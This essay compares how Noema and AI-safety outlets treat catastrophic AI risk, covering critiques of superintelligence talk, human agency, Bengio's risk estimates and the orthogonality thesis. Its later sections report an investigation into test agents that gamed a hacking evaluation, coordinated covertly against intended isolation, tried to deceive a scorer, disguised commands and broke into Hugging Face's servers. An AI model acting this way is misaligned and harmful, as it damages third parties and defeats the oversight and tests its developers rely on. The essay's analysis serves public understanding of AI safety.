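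The essay covers both moderators and labellers, who help to make AI, and drivers, who mostly work under its direction. Neither complaint depends on how capable AI is, and both are still current. In August 2026, Democracy Now! showed a trailer for a film about data workers that features Miceli. But the essay also describes superintelligent machines with their own agency as "far from reality", and treats agency and sentience as almost the same thing. Nobody has shown that any AI is sentient, but the case for agency is stronger, since coding agents now work for hours without supervision.

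James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, made a broader attack in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* in December 2025. He argued that predictions of superintelligence give power to the companies that make those predictions. In his account, a company that warns of extinction can claim to be the only one responsible enough to build the technology, demand enormous investment to stay ahead of a more careless rival, and say there is no time for public debate. He argued that such warnings also make the surveillance of warehouse workers or a biased policing algorithm look trivial by comparison.

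O'Sullivan's best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the directors who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concluded that it was never about saving humanity. The episode is strong evidence that the board could not restrain the company, but it doesn't show whether advanced AI is dangerous. Someone who believed advanced AI was dangerous would find the episode more alarming than O'Sullivan did.

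A warning can also be true even if the person giving it profits from it, and many people who give this one gain nothing from it. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 asked for rules that would slow the companies down. O'Sullivan's own proposals include making developers demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research, which is close to what the scientists recommended. He also credits the theorists of superintelligence with clarifying questions of control. His disagreement with them is therefore mainly about priorities.

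To show that governments favour speculative risks, O'Sullivan cited Executive Order 14110, which placed its strictest duties on the makers of the largest American models, but Donald Trump had revoked it eleven months earlier. O'Sullivan also relied on forecasters' long record of promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades". Their failures justify caution about dates, but they are weak evidence about the systems companies were building in 2025, and progress in 2026 has weakened the argument further. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had announced AGI's arrival in the same magazine two years before O'Sullivan called it "non-existent".

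### Does AI weaken human agency?

Vallor and Agüera y Arcas argued at Noema's fifth-anniversary party in 2025, in a discussion moderated by the journalist Kara Swisher. By Gardels's account, Vallor said that people will lose competence at the thinking they hand over to machines, and with it their independence. She blamed the market incentives that determine what technology companies optimise. In a similar argument quoted in Comment, she says that people acquire virtues by practising them, so leaving moral reasoning to machines leads to "moral deskilling". Agüera y Arcas expected the same technology to amplify agency, as humans and machines grow into a single interdependent intelligence. This follows from his view of intelligence. A profile from the Poggio Lab at MIT summarises his 2025 book as arguing that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of. On that view, the boundary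 between person and tool matters much less.

Vallor and Agüera y Arcas could both be right, because their claims are about different things. A driver with satellite navigation can reach more places than before, but may be worse at finding her way without it. To test Vallor's claim, researchers would have to let one group of workers use AI for a year while a similar group worked without it, then compare the two groups when neither has AI. To test Agüera y Arcas's claim, they would have to compare people using AI with both people alone and AI alone, since a partnership that does no better than the AI alone has gained nothing from the human. Either test should also record who set the goals and how often people rejected bad advice, because someone can produce better work while making fewer of the decisions.

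Some relevant results appear in a later Noema essay. Friedland, in *The Hidden Value In The Human-AI Arrangement*, cited a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 were no more accurate in their diagnoses than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone beat both groups by more than 15 per cent. In a redesigned version, the doctor and the AI made separate assessments and then discussed where they differed. Accuracy rose from 75 per cent without AI to between 82 and 85 per cent with it. Barton Friedland, who runs a company that designs such arrangements, found the same pattern in business:

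- Pharmaceutical salespeople sold 16 per cent more with an AI system adapted to how each of them thought. When their employer imposed the system without adapting it, sales fell about 20 per cent below the level without AI.
- Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those with AI produced work of 40 per cent higher quality on tasks that suited it. On tasks that needed judgement the AI lacked, they did significantly worse than consultants working alone.

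Friedland concluded that the value comes from how people and machines work together. The consultants' mistakes support part of Vallor's argument, since people who accept a fluent wrong answer have stopped using their own judgement. But as Friedland reports them, none of these results shows what people could do once they lost the AI, so they are not evidence of lost skill. The medical results also complicate the case for keeping humans in charge. If GPT-4's lead over unaided doctors was as large in the second study as in the first, it would also have outscored the doctors who worked with it. In that case, the doctors kept their agency, but their diagnoses were worse than GPT-4's alone. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and it is probably harder to show that humans add accuracy to today's stronger models.

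People's agency also depends on who owns the AI. At the party, Swisher said she would rather have Ted Cruz, the conservative senator, in charge of regulating AI than Elon Musk. If a company can change or withdraw the AI in the partnership whenever it likes, the company will hold some of the agency that Agüera y Arcas expects people to gain.

### The September 2026 reading list

On September 29, 2026, the editors of Noema (2026) recommended ten pieces on AI, some recent and others from the archive that they thought had "proven prescient". Three are by academics: Vallor, O'Sullivan and the economist David Autor. Two come from people in business, one by Friedland and the other an interview with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Two are by writers and editors, Jacob Dreyer and Nils Gilman, who was Noema's deputy editor at its launch. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, who research AI policy,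 wrote one together. The editors mostly listed names without occupations, so this count leaves out "How AI Will Change Us", by Houda Nait El Barj, and "When The Machines Deserve Our Consideration".

By main concern, all ten divide as follows:

| Main concern | Items | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 3 | Gilman on careers, Autor on the middle class, Friedland on human judgement |
| Consciousness | 2 | Vallor, and "When The Machines Deserve Our Consideration" |
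| Wealth | 1 | Huang and Manning on sharing AI's gains |
| Geopolitics | 1 | Dreyer on Chinese and American attitudes |
| Relationships | 1 | Nait El Barj on what people will still need from one another |
| Power | 1 | O'Sullivan |
| Loss of control | 1 | Schmidt on when to "pull the plug" |

Some of these placements are debatable. Vallor cares most about human agency, which has no row, and Friedland begins with consciousness before turning to work. Schmidt also talks about China, so a stricter reader could move him to geopolitics, which would leave nothing under loss of control.

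The list is better evidence of Noema's editorial stance than any single essay, because the editors chose and signed it. They gave the most space to work and wealth, with four items. They also included two essays, in which Vallor and O'Sullivan argue that the fear of superhuman AI misdirects the public, but only one interview that discusses switching a system off. Neither Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay nor Gardels's report on the Venice statement is on the list.

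Ten items are too few to establish a preference, though. Even if three in ten of Noema's AI articles were about loss of control, a random sample of ten would include at most one of them about 15 per cent of the time. The editors also didn't choose at random. They may have wanted variety, or pieces that work well as audio, since they also offered the list as a playlist. A count of every AI article since 2020 would be much better evidence, but it wouldn't show what the editors had turned down.

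## How Noema and safety-focused outlets treat catastrophic risk

Noema has published two essays that call the fear of a rogue AI mistaken. In 2023, four researchers argued that AI depends too heavily on people to wipe them out. In October 2026, two other writers argued that a truly general intelligence would question a disastrous command instead of obeying it. Both arguments can now be tested against a real case, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026. People who work on AI safety focused more on why the agents did it and who should investigate than on whether the agents counted as rogue.

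### Could an AI that needs people destroy them?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, responded to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group. Leading AI scientists had signed the statement in May 2023, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Three of the four authors belonged to Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. All four accepted that a superintelligent AI might one day cause extinction, and that a much less intelligent one could kill millions if connected to nuclear weapons. They denied only that extinction by a rogue superintelligence deserved to be a global priority.

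They assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, then asked how it could kill everyone. Superior intelligence has not usually decided which species die out. Plants spread rapidly in the Late Devonian and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them brighter than a plant. When one species does eliminate another, it does so in one of three ways, and Richards and colleagues thought AI was badly placed for all of them:

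- **Competing for resources.** People supply AI with its energy, chips and networks. Until mines, ports, power stations and chip factories could all run without workers, an AI that killed humans would be destroying its own life support.
- **Hunting.** AI cannot physically hunt anyone. It could kill on a huge scale only with weapons of mass destruction, which governments would first have to build and put under its control.
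- **Changing the environment.** AI's carbon emissions were tiny beside those of construction and transport, and people decide how many data centres to build.

Each step towards disaster would therefore be a "checkpoint" where people could see the danger growing and intervene.

This is a good reason to think that no AI will deliberately exterminate humanity soon, but a weaker reason to think that humans will stay in control. An AI that needed miners and engineers would have a motive to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. The Devonian example also supports the other side, since the plants killed other species without intending to. Bengio makes the same point with Stuart Russell's example of gorillas, which humans are driving towards extinction as a side effect of pursuing other things, such as profit.

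Bengio had also answered the objection that an AI has no body. An AI that was good at language but bad at robotics could persuade or pay people to act for it, and organised criminals might do the work without knowing who their client was. Richards and colleagues anticipated this argument and recommended teaching people to recognise manipulation, as companies already do with phishing. Such training would help against today's scams, but it may not protect people from the superintelligence that Richards and colleagues had granted for the sake of argument, since many people who take phishing training still fall for human scammers.

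Checkpoints also work only if people are willing to stop. Bengio cites the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, as a case where people went ahead although there had been uncertainty about whether it might ignite the atmosphere. He adds that people who have come to rely on an AI's services may resist unplugging it. Each new hospital or bank that cannot work without AI makes it harder to shut off.

### Probability and attention

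Richards and colleagues compared the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so avoiding hell outweighs every other concern. They suspected that few AI researchers really accept the AI version, because people who did would want to stop AI research immediately or even bomb data centres.

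Bengio's argument needs no infinities. His poll of experts asks how likely it is that people will know how to build affordable superhuman AI within ten years (*A*), that somebody would then order it to do something catastrophic (*B*), that somebody would make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (*C*), and that existing defences would hold (*D*). The approximate risk is

*P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))] × (1 − *P*(D)).

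Suppose an expert answers 50, 30, 30 and 80 per cent. The middle term is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.2, or about 5 per cent. An expert with more faith in the defences might put *D* at 99 per cent, which lowers the risk to about 0.25 per cent. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, even this lower risk would mean an expected 20 million deaths.

These numbers are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. The checkpoints amount to a claim that *D* is very close to 100 per cent. If that claim is right, Richards and colleagues win the argument without the comparison with Pascal, which doesn't help them if the claim is wrong. Bengio also separates "unlikely" from "uncertain". When a scenario is plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks people should work on the details before they dismiss it.

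In the other half of the 2023 essay, Richards and colleagues argued that because governments pass only so many laws a year, a focus on extinction would crowd out work on surveillance, biased models and jobs. They did not see work on those problems as a threat to work on extinction. Some remedies could also conflict. A ban on releasing models openly might help contain a dangerous system, but it could also hide models from outside scrutiny and protect monopolies.

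Bengio replies to this kind of objection that nobody ignores future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts, and that audits and oversight help with both present and future harms. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026 by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, safety campaigners long had the opposite fear, that popular causes such as jobs would push extinction risk out of legislation altogether. The article cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Extinction risk has evidently not monopolised the public's attention, though the poll doesn't measure how concern about it affected research budgets or legislators' time.

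### Would a general intelligence know better?

Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, make a philosophical argument against the fear that an AI will pursue a harmless request so single-mindedly that it lies, blackmails or seizes resources. Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Suhendra studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford. A chess engine is that literal, but it works in a closed world where the goal is fixed and every position is legal. An AI with general abilities has to cope with situations its makers never foresaw. Archer and Suhendra argue that this includes noticing when the world has made an instruction absurd, and then asking what the instruction was for. They see a contradiction in the idea of a rogue superintelligence, which would have to be general enough to defeat humanity but too limited to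 notice that its plan made no sense.

Archer and Suhendra call language models "plot extenders". A model continues a story that its context has already started, and it cannot take responsibility for the story because it cannot experience it as having become incoherent. They don't think a body or tools alone would change this. On this view, the famous incidents of AI misbehaviour show the limits of the models' generality. They still think AI is risky, but they consider the rogue-AI story a distraction from the real risk.

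The standard objection is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. A fraudster, for example, understands what his victims want, which helps him rob them. Bengio doesn't use the term, but he relies on the idea when he says that an AI may understand what people want and still not do it. He points out that researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines, and can train one solely to win at Go.

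Archer and Suhendra could fairly answer that Go is another closed world. Bengio's human examples are harder for them to answer. People have the kind of general intelligence Archer and Suhendra describe, yet some people reflect on a terrible plan and still go ahead. Reflection can lead an agent to reject a bad goal only if the agent has some other value that gives it a reason to.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it doesn't predict which ones training will produce. Bengio concedes that most humans cannot simply replace their compassion. An AI trained on human writing might also be hard to turn against people. But the thesis does rule out a guarantee of safety, and Archer and Suhendra's argument would need to provide one if it were meant to reassure anyone.

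They could also make the claim true by defining "general" intelligence as only the kind that takes responsibility for its plans. But then a system could be better than any human at hacking and persuasion without being general, and people would have just as much reason to fear it.

### What OpenAI's agents did

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account of the break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its researchers wrote the report with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts.

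OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on their ability to attack software. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. This was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, which the test's designers had not intended. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. About 1,200 agents used the store this way.

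Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without attacking anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it, so they spent days trying to deceive or tamper with the scorer. To do this, they broke into Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The check they were trying to beat apparently did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

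Archer and Suhendra could take some comfort from this. Hundreds of agents carried out a crime to learn about a check that nobody was running, when a sensible employee would have told the boss that the assignment was impossible. The agents had great technical skill but hardly any sense of what the exercise was for.

Other details fit the theory badly. METR and Redwood Research found that of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they realised it was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". One agent hesitated to end its own run early for the group's benefit, considered what it would lose, and then agreed. Another stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. Readers quoted its reasoning in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation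 of agents’ behavior*. So the agents were able to consider whether the plan was acceptable, and most of them did so and carried on.

Archer and Suhendra might reply that the agents were only continuing a plot in which characters have doubts. That explanation would not have helped Hugging Face, and no transcript could refute it, because a transcript contains only text.

The incident supports Richards and colleagues in several ways. The damage was far from extinction, the causes included a badly designed test and login details exposed on the internet, and the agents ran on computers that people owned and could turn off. OpenAI later deactivated the main model, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. But a checkpoint works only if someone is monitoring it, and OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical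 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The attack had faded on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators could not establish. A week's delay would hardly matter for the slower checkpoints Richards and colleagues had in mind, such as the automation of every port and chip factory, but it matters a great deal for anything an AI can do over a network.

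The evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, agreed on seven questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information from their report. Because there was so much text, the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had produced about 5 per cent of the activity. They found that it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The questions also left out how the behaviour arose in training, which would be better evidence than the transcripts of whether it reflects a stable goal.

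### Does the word "rogue" matter?

Objections to the word "rogue" also come from outside Noema, and from writers who aren't trying to calm the public. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), published three weeks before Archer and Suhendra's essay, calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The same article counts three major incidents of agents escaping their test environments, and its headline reports that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down.

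The Hugging Face agents clearly acted against their developers' intentions, but it is doubtful that they also resisted correction, as a rogue AI would. They built a method for running one command while appearing to run another, and at least 96 transcripts contain traces of it. But these were small tests, and the purpose was to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in his summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That distinction is useful to engineers, because an agent that cheats on tests needs a different remedy from one that hides from its operators, but it makes very little difference to the owner of the servers.

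Noema nevertheless repeatedly makes this correction in its headlines. In the headline of Shannon Vallor's essay, the danger of superhuman AI "is not what you think", and in October 2026 the AIs were "not going rogue". In *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, Gardels reported the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that the real danger comes from banal AI bureaucrats, not rogue robots. The magazine is not complacent, since Vallor and Harari were both warning of dangers. It has also given space to people who fear loss of control, in Gardels's report on the Venice statement and the interview with Eric Schmidt. But a reader who followed only the headlines would learn much more about why the popular fear is naive than about what specialists fear.

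### The safety-focused outlets

Transformer, by contrast, treats severe risk as news. It is published by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and describes itself as a "weekly briefing of what matters in AI". In July 2025, *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* led with OpenAI's warning that its new product might help a novice cause severe biological harm. The following June, *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* led with the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model, above items on a Senate bill package and the G7 summit. In both, Transformer assumes the risk deserves attention and reports what companies and politicians are doing about it.

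Two other safety-focused outlets are more like Noema because they publish essays. The Center for AI Safety, which released the 2023 extinction statement, supports AI Frontiers, where outside experts debate AI's effects. Asterisk, a quarterly magazine, grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good and that steered much talent and money into early AI safety research. Noema's patron has causes of his own, but he did not found the magazine to reduce AI risk.

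Safety-focused outlets publish criticism of their own side. *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a San Francisco protest in March 2026 that drew a couple of hundred people at most, nearly all of them white and most of them men. It blames the field for working for years through private meetings and long technical posts. It also says that people AI already harms, such as content moderators in Nairobi, are among the least represented in the movement. Adrienne Williams and her co-authors might have made that last point in Noema, but they would not have concluded, as the article does, that campaigns about jobs and surveillance could get extinction onto the political agenda. Anton Leicht, a commentator quoted in the article, fears that a populist movement would end up dropping extinction instead, though neither he nor Transformer doubts that the risk is real.

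The two kinds of writing differ most clearly in how they treated the break-in. Archer and Suhendra asked whether it was evidence of rogue AI, and argued mainly from an account of what general intelligence is. METR and Redwood Research studied transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to find out what the agents had done and what reasons they gave. They concluded that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer, which corrected the first reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had repeated OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that AI companies log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

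On LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers and amateurs debate, several readers thought this did not go far enough. They complained that the team was too small, that it had used one of the subjects of its investigation to read the evidence, and that OpenAI's power to redact made the word "independent" misleading. One suggested that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents, with the kind of access American investigators have after a plane crash. Another put much of the blame on the test, arguing that a hacking exercise in which a third of the tasks are impossible practically encourages cheating and should be retired immediately.
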